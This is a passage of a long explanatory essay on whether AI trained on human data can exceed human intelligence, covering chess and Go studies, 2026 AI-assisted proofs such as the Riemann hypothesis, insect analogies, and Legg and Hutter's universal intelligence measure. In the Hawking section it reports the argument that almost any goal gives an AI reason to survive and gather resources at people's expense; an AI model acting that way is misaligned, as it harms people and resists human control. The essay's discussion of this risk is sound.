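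Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this with real games in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. At a temperature close to zero, it played at a level of about 1500. With a 500-point rating lead, it would be expected to score about 95% against the strongest player it had learned from. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also surpassed the players it had learned from.

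A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not clearly surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that its training games were less diverse. Stronger players make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are more likely to be common to everyone, so taking a vote among the players corrects less. This fits the experiment in which a network trained on human Go games fell far behind its self-taught counterpart. Averaging can remove errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors people share, which are the ones Silver and Sutton worry about.

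### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Predicting a text can also take more intelligence than writing it, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor 8,633, which is much harder. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

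Much scientific writing records what someone observed. For example, a chemist mixes two substances and writes down what happens. Predicting that sentence requires enough knowledge of chemistry to predict the result. Similarly, Brahe could record the position of Mars by looking, but predicting the next entry in his tables requires knowledge of how Mars moves.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, reported that people did worse than even small language models at guessing the next token of web text. So human performance is not the upper limit for the skill that base models train on.

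Yudkowsky's argument shows that learning from people need not limit a model to human ability, but it does not show that any model will exceed that level. Training rewards better prediction, but a model may still find no method better than guessing. It may also predict well by using a shortcut, as Vafa's model did with orbits.

### New theorems from familiar ideas

By 2026, models that began with human text were proving theorems that no person had proved, which gave a more direct way to test whether such models could go beyond that text.

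In May a model from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found a grid-like arrangement with many such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could have many more. According to OpenAI, the model's proof replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter in geometry. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

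The next results followed the same pattern. In August an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. It failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic credits decades of earlier research by mathematicians for the improvement. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the model used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

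In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. One was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which still implies most of the hypothesis's consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that any proof would. The article quoted Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques were part of the proof, calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

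Someone who believed in the abstraction barrier would predict these results, since the models recombined human concepts, though very skillfully. But the barrier might matter little in practice, because recombination was enough to solve problems that experts had thought required something new.

### A construction that looked alien

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in the same October release is harder to describe as recombination. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that a problem about meeting many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

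Suppose each town on a map must get one of k colours, and each road has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one town and letting the rules determine the rest. According to the conjecture, if the best colouring breaks just a few rules and there are enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even a small fraction of the rules is NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large family of famously difficult problems.

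Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a long string of symbols, so that reading a few symbols at random reveals whether the string is valid. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, said that OpenAI's model had invented "a completely new bizarre code". She described it as "some alien craziness", built by a strange recursive construction and different from both codes that researchers normally use. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published these remarks in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

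This is the best evidence so far that a model which began with human text can invent a mathematical object that people had not thought of. It rests on one expert's text messages from the night of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz also suspected that a proof using a more natural, known code might exist, so the strange object may not have been necessary. The code is also a construction in existing mathematics. No theorem can test Lerchner's hypothesis, because it is about concepts drawn from the physical world.

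### Answers that experts did not expect

Several of the 2026 results contradict what people believed, whereas an echo chamber would repeat it. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on Erdős's problem because they believed his conjecture. In October, OpenAI's models also solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped pose in 2007. Aaronson said the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

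The most striking case is matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables of n rows and n columns. Researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s, and many were certain that the best possible value was 2. In October OpenAI's models found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November they proved that no method can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps, the new method takes a billion, and a method with an exponent of 2 would have taken a hundred million. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in his field.

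Models trained on those experts' writings were presumably exposed many times to the view that the exponent was probably 2. They could still reject it because a proof's validity does not depend on what anyone believes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that primes are spread almost as evenly as chance would allow. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below one million. The actual count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. Under the hypothesis, the difference for primes below n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is one million. The weaker theorem from October put the zeros at most 3/8 away from where Riemann placed them, which allowed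 an error of about n^(7/8) instead of n^(1/2).

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed every step.

Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a new idea. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At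 the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will need years to extract and explain the ideas.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have given none. Their view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but it does not bear on whether human data limits a system. If a model can establish truths by arguments too long for any person to follow, it exceeds people in one way, even if not a very satisfying one.

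According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), a person, Alpöge, also contributed to the result by steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Williams also mentions a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is correct, people could have proved the theorem without AI, though no one had finished a proof before Claude did.

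### What the companies have disclosed about training

OpenAI and Anthropic have said more publicly about how these models worked on the problems than about how the companies trained them. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing as the first stage, or more. The models behind the 2026 proofs therefore probably learned from both human text and a great deal of practice, but outsiders do not know the proportions.

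In Anthropic's account of the August run, one copy of Claude coordinated the work for 54 hours and did almost no mathematics itself. It sent written instructions to other copies and never used the network, so it relied on its training and the other copies' reports. Anthropic says each copy also had to try its argument on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument seemed to work there too, it had to contain an error. The result of this test, like that of a proof checker, does not depend on human opinion.

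The results therefore show that a model which starts from human text can go beyond human knowledge. They also support Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that *imitation alone* will not take it there. Silver and Sutton had used AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience, even though it began with human proofs. On their account, a model that starts with human text and then practises against a verifier is already partly in the era of experience.

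How far the success extends depends on where such checks exist. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over to much besides mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, in a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The two views are closer than they sound, because a wedding plan has no definite test. They differ over how much of what matters can be definitely tested, and Yudkowsky thinks AI research can be.

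### The companies betting on experience

Silver and Sutton are both pursuing learning from experience outside the large laboratories. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has $1.1 billion to spend on reinforcement learning, but his best-known programs learned in exact simulators with clear rewards. To go beyond those programs, the company needs either simulators good enough for much messier problems or agents that learn directly from the world, where trials are slow.

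Sutton's venture, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that he presented at a reinforcement learning conference in 2025. The agent starts without built-in knowledge of its world and repeats a cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It constructs *features*, which are aspects of its experience worth noticing. A robot might come to register that a door is open.
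2. It sets itself the task of bringing about a feature, such as getting the door open.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that achieves this, along with a condition for stopping.
4. It learns to predict where each option leads.
5. It plans with these predictions, and keeps the features that turn out to be useful.

Planning in such large steps would save a lot of computation, since one step such as "open the door" might replace hundreds of small movements. The cycle is also meant to form new concepts from raw experience and then build further concepts on them, which Lerchner thinks text-trained models cannot do.

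Sutton acknowledged that two necessary parts did not yet exist. One is a neural network that can keep learning indefinitely without losing its earlier skills or its ability to learn. The other is a reliable way to generate good new features. This second problem is the same as the abstraction barrier, and removing human data from training does not by itself solve it.

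## Whether a superintelligence would see us as we see insects

If a machine formed its own concepts, people might be unable to follow its thinking. Some writers compare the gap they expect to the one between people and insects. They often mean different things by this, and some of these claims are much easier to defend than others.

### Horses, ants and snails

The comparison is older than computers. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in an 1863 newspaper essay, *Darwin among the Machines*, that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat us kindly because they would need us. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a soldier says the Martian invasion was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". He says ants build their cities and fight their own wars until people want them out of the way.

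The best-known modern version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose 2015 answers to questions on Reddit are reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Hawking said that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill without hating ants. In the same way, he argued, an AI that is very good at pursuing goals different from ours could harm us without malice. In a separate answer, about ability rather than goals, he said that AI might improve itself until there were "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

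Newspapers conflated the two ideas. The Independent's article *Stephen Hawking* put the anthill remark under a headline about AI wiping out humanity when it gets too clever, "as humans will be like ants". Hawking had not said that cleverness was why the engineer cared so little about the ants' fate.

The claim that a superintelligence would see us as insects could mean that it would be able to do far more than we can, that we would not understand its reasons even if it explained them, or that it would not care what happened to us. A gap in ability does not imply a gap in understanding, because following an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, anyone told that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can check it with a pencil. A mind that worked like ours but a million times faster would have an enormous advantage over us, yet it could explain its conclusions in terms we already use.

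A gap in understanding does not imply indifference. Newborns understand none of their parents' reasons, but their parents look after them anyway. People can also be indifferent without such a gap, since they have enslaved and killed others who understood them well.

### Why people ignore anthills

Hawking told another questioner that a designed AI, unlike an evolved animal, could in principle have any goals. If so, how it treats us depends on its goals, and its intelligence determines only how well it achieves them. He added that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and acquire resources, which could hurt people who need the same resources. This danger would exist even if the AI were only slightly more capable than us.

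In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes the argument that a superintelligence would have no use for us because we have no use for ants. She points out that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes or looking for leaks, and that we would gladly give them sugar in return if we could explain the job. We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

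She is right that language makes our position very different from that of ants, but trade protects people only while their work is worth more than the land and energy they use. Butler's horses show what can happen when it is worth less. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well as before, but tractors did it more cheaply.

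People also disregard ants partly because they doubt that ants can suffer. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses and crabs but not insects. A superintelligence would have much better evidence that humans can suffer. Our capacity to suffer doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, but nothing guarantees that the machine would care about it.

### Yudkowsky's scale

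The claim about ability owes a lot to a diagram that Yudkowsky used in lectures. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the Read the Sequences website, argues that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The line he drew extends far to the right of Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, with the two humans almost touching.

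Yudkowsky grouped humans together because their brains have the same parts. Einstein may have had "some minor genetic differences", but a chimpanzee could not tell him from the village idiot. Yudkowsky also thought human brains were badly suited to science, since they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper despite having trillions of connections. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, but nobody has nearly that many.

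The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who pictured a planet-sized computer at that end, was speechless. He admitted, though, that he had taken such examples from science fiction and that fiction is not evidence.

In the comments on *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a reader of the essay raised a better objection, pointing out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If shared brain parts made two minds close in ability, a mouse would be close to Einstein too, so sharing those parts can't show that the two humans are close.

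Hofstadter and Yudkowsky can both be right if the diagram combines two scales, one for design and one for contributions to physics. Einstein and an average person are nearly identical in design, but they are about as far apart as two people can be in their contributions to physics, where the average person is level with the mouse. If such small differences in design can produce such large differences in results, it would be surprising if no further change to the design could produce another large difference. Hofstadter's objection therefore gives little reason to think that Einstein was near the top.

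### What a bee can learn

Insects are a more demanding comparison than chimpanzees, and neuron counts give a first idea of the size of the gap.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | A human has |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 610,000 times as many |
| Honeybee | About 1 million | 86,000 times as many |
| Human | About 86 billion | – |

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the total computing available to AI, counting improvements in algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 86,000 in just under five years. This does not mean that machines will then compare to us as we compare to bees, because the organisation of neurons matters at least as much as their number. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in a part of the brain that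 helps control movement.

Bees are also more capable than the comparison suggests. Scarlett Howard and colleagues (2019) taught 14 honeybees a form of arithmetic. Each bee flew into a maze and saw a group of shapes, which were blue if it should add one to their number and yellow if it should subtract one. It then chose between two groups, one with the right number. The correct choice led to sugar water and the wrong one to bitter quinine. After 100 trials, the bees chose correctly 60% to 75% of the time in tests without rewards, where guessing would give 50%.

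The bees may not have been counting. HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues (2021) found that bees in a similar experiment used visual patterns that happened to vary with the number of shapes. Even that is impressive learning for an animal with a brain the size of a sesame seed.

Bees can also learn from each other. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing one tab out of the way and then another. Bees that tried the box on their own for as long as 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by giving them an extra reward after the first push. Five of the 15 bees that then foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps, although they got no reward for the first. Programs needed the same kinds of help in harder games. DreamerV3 received extra rewards for steps toward getting a diamond in Minecraft, and AlphaStar began by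 copying people.

Bees and people both learn, but a bee needs dozens of rewarded trials to pick up a rule that a child can learn from one sentence. As far as anyone knows, no bee can be told a rule it has never seen in action. People can also write down what they learn, so the next generation starts from there. If language made most of the difference, a superintelligence would need another advantage of that kind, not just more neurons, to be as far above us as we are above bees.

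### Whether one scale can rank such different minds

Many critics reject the idea of ranking minds on a single line. "I don't buy the idea of intelligence as a scalar value," one of Yudkowsky's readers wrote, meaning that no single number can describe it. Evolution is no basis for such a ranking either. The ancestors of bees and humans separated more than 500 million years ago, and each lineage has since adapted to its own problems, so bees are not an earlier stage of human evolution.

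Animals can also beat us at particular tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second. Ayumu then touched their positions in the right order about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%. Two other researchers later found that people could match him if they practised as much, so he may not really be better at the task than we are. Still, the comparison shows how easily a ranking can depend on the choice of test.

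A made-up example shows exactly when that choice matters. Suppose we could score three minds out of ten on three abilities:

| | Memory | Language | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Human | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Machine | 8 | 9.5 | 7 |

If the abilities count equally, the human averages 6.3 and the bee 2.3. If navigation counts for 90% and the others for 5% each, the bee scores 5.45 and the human 4.35. Whether the human or the bee ranks higher therefore depends on the weights. The machine ranks first under any weights because it has the highest score in every column.

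Even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions, one mind can exceed another on all of them. This is the usual reply to the critics, and it works. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as this kind of advantage. But they also expect progress to be uneven, so that the first AI to match the median person overall will already be far better than people at many things. The critics' point applies in full to a machine until it has caught up with people on its weakest abilities.

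The reply still doesn't justify the insect comparison. A machine that exceeded people on every task would be above us, but that alone wouldn't show how far above. Claiming that it is as far above us as we are above insects means comparing two distances, which requires a scale with units. One proposed measure averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, but nobody can calculate it for a bee. The comparison is therefore best read as a vivid way of saying that the machine would be very far above us.

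### Deutsch's argument that there is no higher kind of mind

The physicist David Deutsch argues that the step from insect to human can happen only once. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any ordinary computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
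2. A brain is a physical object, and a computer could in principle reproduce whatever it does.
3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and there is no subject to which they can't apply this method.
4. If another mind had an explanation that we lacked, it would be because of its hardware or its ideas. We can make up for hardware with paper, computers and time, and we can learn the ideas.

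Number systems show why Deutsch thinks the step can't be repeated. A tribe with words only for one, two and three can't name the number of stars in the sky. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, people can write any whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter to write but wouldn't let people write any new ones. Deutsch thinks minds made a similar jump. An insect's behaviour comes mostly from its genes, while a person can take up any problem, so he sees no further jump to make. On this view, a superintelligence would be a person who thinks faster and remembers more.

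Deutsch also argues that believing in limits on human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural. If part of the world followed laws that people could never grasp, it would be no different to us from a place ruled by gods.

The forum post *Why do people think humans are stupid* similarly suggests that the median human is probably closer to the best possible mind than to a honeybee. Its argument is that the only concepts people can't grasp are those too big for working memory, and that a pen or a laptop removes that limit. One reply makes Bostrom's point that humans are only just clever enough to build a civilization. The two views are compatible, since universality may be a threshold that humans crossed recently and only barely.

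### What the argument leaves out

Turing's work supports the first step, about computation. The argument also depends on the third step, about explanation, which nobody has proved. The first could be true and the third false, because a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Searle wanted to show that computers understand nothing, but a person can reject that conclusion and still accept that following the rules isn't enough for understanding.

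Reproducing a brain's computation by hand would also take far too long. Bostrom estimates that a brain carries out about 10^17 operations a second, so a person with a pencil who did one operation a second would need three billion years to reproduce one second of it. By comparison, someone could read the 17 million lines of Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 years, at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day. But to understand the proof in the way mathematicians want, they would have to remember what the early lines were for when they reached the late ones.

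Deutsch can answer that people will build better tools and that mathematicians will find a shorter proof, as they often do. But no law guarantees that a short explanation exists. And if a machine has to do most of the remembering and comparing, it becomes hard to say that the person is the one who understands.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, that makes little difference to what they can do. A beginner and a grandmaster are equally universal explainers, but the grandmaster still wins every game. Being able to work out a superintelligence's plan in 50 years would not make us safer if the plan took a week to carry out. Deutsch's argument is a serious reply to the claim that we could never understand such a mind, but it doesn't address whether that mind could outdo us or would care about us.

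### McGinn and closed questions

The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees with Deutsch about what a mind can understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he wrote that a type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the idea of an electron. More time or a notebook would not help, because the monkey can't form the concept it would need to write down. McGinn thought it would be odd if humans were the only species without such limits.

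McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and about the brain through the senses, which don't reveal consciousness. McGinn argued that neither could reveal a property connecting the two, so people can't form a concept of it. He answered the charge of believing in the supernatural by insisting that the property was perfectly natural. He thought the limit was in human minds, and that another kind of mind might find the property simple.

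The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys can't understand the question about electrons, while people can ask about consciousness and recognise bad answers. He thought this made humans unlike any animal that is cognitively closed to something. Curved space-time is another reason for doubt, because physicists formed the concept with the help of mathematics even though nobody can see or introspect it.

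McGinn's view is hard to test, since nobody can explain an example of a truth that humans can't grasp. The argument from other animals makes it plausible that human understanding has some limit, but it doesn't show whether that limit affects anything that matters to us. It also gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be free of the same limit, particularly one that learned its concepts from people.

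### Whether people can follow superhuman chess

People may have trouble following a superintelligence's reasons. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think in broad abstractions because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can take in several books in seconds has less need to compress what it knows, so it might form very different abstractions or none at all. Board games offer some evidence on whether people can follow a better player's reasons.

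Something like this seems to happen in chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its tests detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The network may have replaced the human concepts with its own, or kept them in a form the tests did not detect.

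Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people some of AlphaZero's own concepts. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. When the program searches, it finds a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

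at each point along the lines. Suppose the lists have only three numbers, and the preferred position is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) while the rejected one is (0.2, 0.4, 0.5). Then v = (1, 0, 0) works, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2. Whatever the first number stands for is a candidate concept, even if nobody has a name for it.

Most candidates are useless, so Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if positions illustrating it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's games could.

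Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. AlphaZero can't explain the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples alone.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If practice made no difference, and each player was as likely to get worse as better, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Some of the gain may also have come from getting used to the puzzles. The filters also removed any concept that another version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn *some* of what AlphaZero knows, which a honeybee could not do with any amount of training, but it doesn't show how much is left.

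### How human Go changed after 2016

AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol only one time in 10,000. After losing to AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

Professionals soon began to learn from the programs. Researchers can measure this by having a strong program estimate how much each human move lowers the player's chance of winning, compared with the best available move. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and by two points in less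 than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

Other things might have changed in 2017, so Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the new programs with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. The soldiers showed no significant improvement. They presumably also had less time for Go, but the comparison strongly suggests that the programs caused the other players' improvement.

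Go players certainly copied some of the programs' moves, and they could have improved that way without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals have chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero far more often since 2017. But memorised moves stop helping as soon as an opponent does something unexpected. In a second study, of more than 5.8 million professional moves between 1950 and 2021, Shin and colleagues found that players also began to make more moves that nobody had recorded before, and that these new moves were associated with better play. We would expect this if players had absorbed some of the ideas behind the programs' moves.

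The programs are still far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating at no more than 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. If the ratings were reliable across so large a gap, the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games. So in Go, the gap in understanding is much smaller than the gap in ability. With the ring attack, people even came to understand something about the game that the best programs had missed.

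## How much room there is above human intelligence

The gap between people and Go programs can't grow without limit, because no player can do better than perfect play. How far a mind could surpass ours depends on the task, how much computation physics allows, and how much ability each extra unit of computation adds.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling. Two careful children always draw, and a superintelligence playing either of them would draw as well.

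Checkers has a much higher ceiling, and its exact level is known. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, 2007) reported that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked almost continuously since 1989 to solve it, a problem about a million times more complex than Connect Four. The best human player, the mathematician Marion Tinsley, was already close to this ceiling. He lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995.

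Nobody has solved chess, but the best programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 games in their 1,000-game match. The Top Chess Engine Championship makes draws less likely by imposing openings that favour one side, and each program plays both sides of each opening. Even so, 61 of the 100 games in one final were draws, going by the score in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports 47% draws in a later final, and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports 43% in the next one.

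Frequent draws between chess programs suggest that they are near perfect play but don't prove it, because two programs with the same blind spot would also draw. The programs still make mistakes, at least in awkward openings. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has won twelve championships in a row, which it could not have done if its opponents played perfectly.

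The surest way to tell whether people are near a task's ceiling is to compare them with perfect play, which is possible for checkers but not for Go. When perfect play isn't known, researchers can look for a better player. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins showed that Go professionals had been well below the ceiling, though nobody could have measured this ten years earlier. If no better player exists, researchers can give the best one ten times as long to think. If it then plays better, there is still room for improvement. Otherwise, it may have reached the ceiling, or its method may just have stopped benefiting from more time, so researchers have to try a different method.

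### Forecasts that no mind can extend for long

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error is 100 times the original measurement error, the forecast lasts about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days. Measuring everything 100 times more precisely would add only another 13 days.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real limit is stricter, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in precision therefore gains less time than the last. If the first improvement gains four days and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches eight days, however precise the measurements become. Meteorologists have usually put the limit at about two weeks.

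*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. The study used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, which then stayed accurate for at least 33 days. But these were *hindcasts*, and the adjustments relied on knowing how the weather had turned out. The result therefore shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could have found them in time. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses a further doubt about whether AI weather models reproduce the growth of small errors at all. If they don't, they may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

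Better forecasters might predict the weather days or weeks further ahead, but no amount of intelligence would let anyone forecast the weather on a particular afternoon ten years from now.

### A formula for intelligence in general

A ceiling on one task says little about intelligence, which covers many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later joined Genewein in writing *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure that covers all of them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the definition into a formula:

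Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
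- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the *reference machine*.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that Solomonoff's predictor gives to programs, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

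Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent gets a reward if it keeps pressing the right button. The other is chess, with its description shortened to 10 bits to keep the numbers readable.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

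The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The simple learner scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/1,024, which is about 0.1, a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a basic program that just records which actions have led to rewards.

Legg and Hutter could not say where people belong on this scale. They expected people to do well in simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

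### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined. It extends Solomonoff's predictor to a learner that also acts. At each step, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, given the actions it took.
2. It weights these programs as Solomonoff's predictor does, so the shortest ones count most.
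3. It works out the average future reward of every possible plan across all these programs.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

No agent can have a higher weighted average reward over all environments than AIXI, because AIXI maximises that average. Another agent can still beat it in a particular environment.

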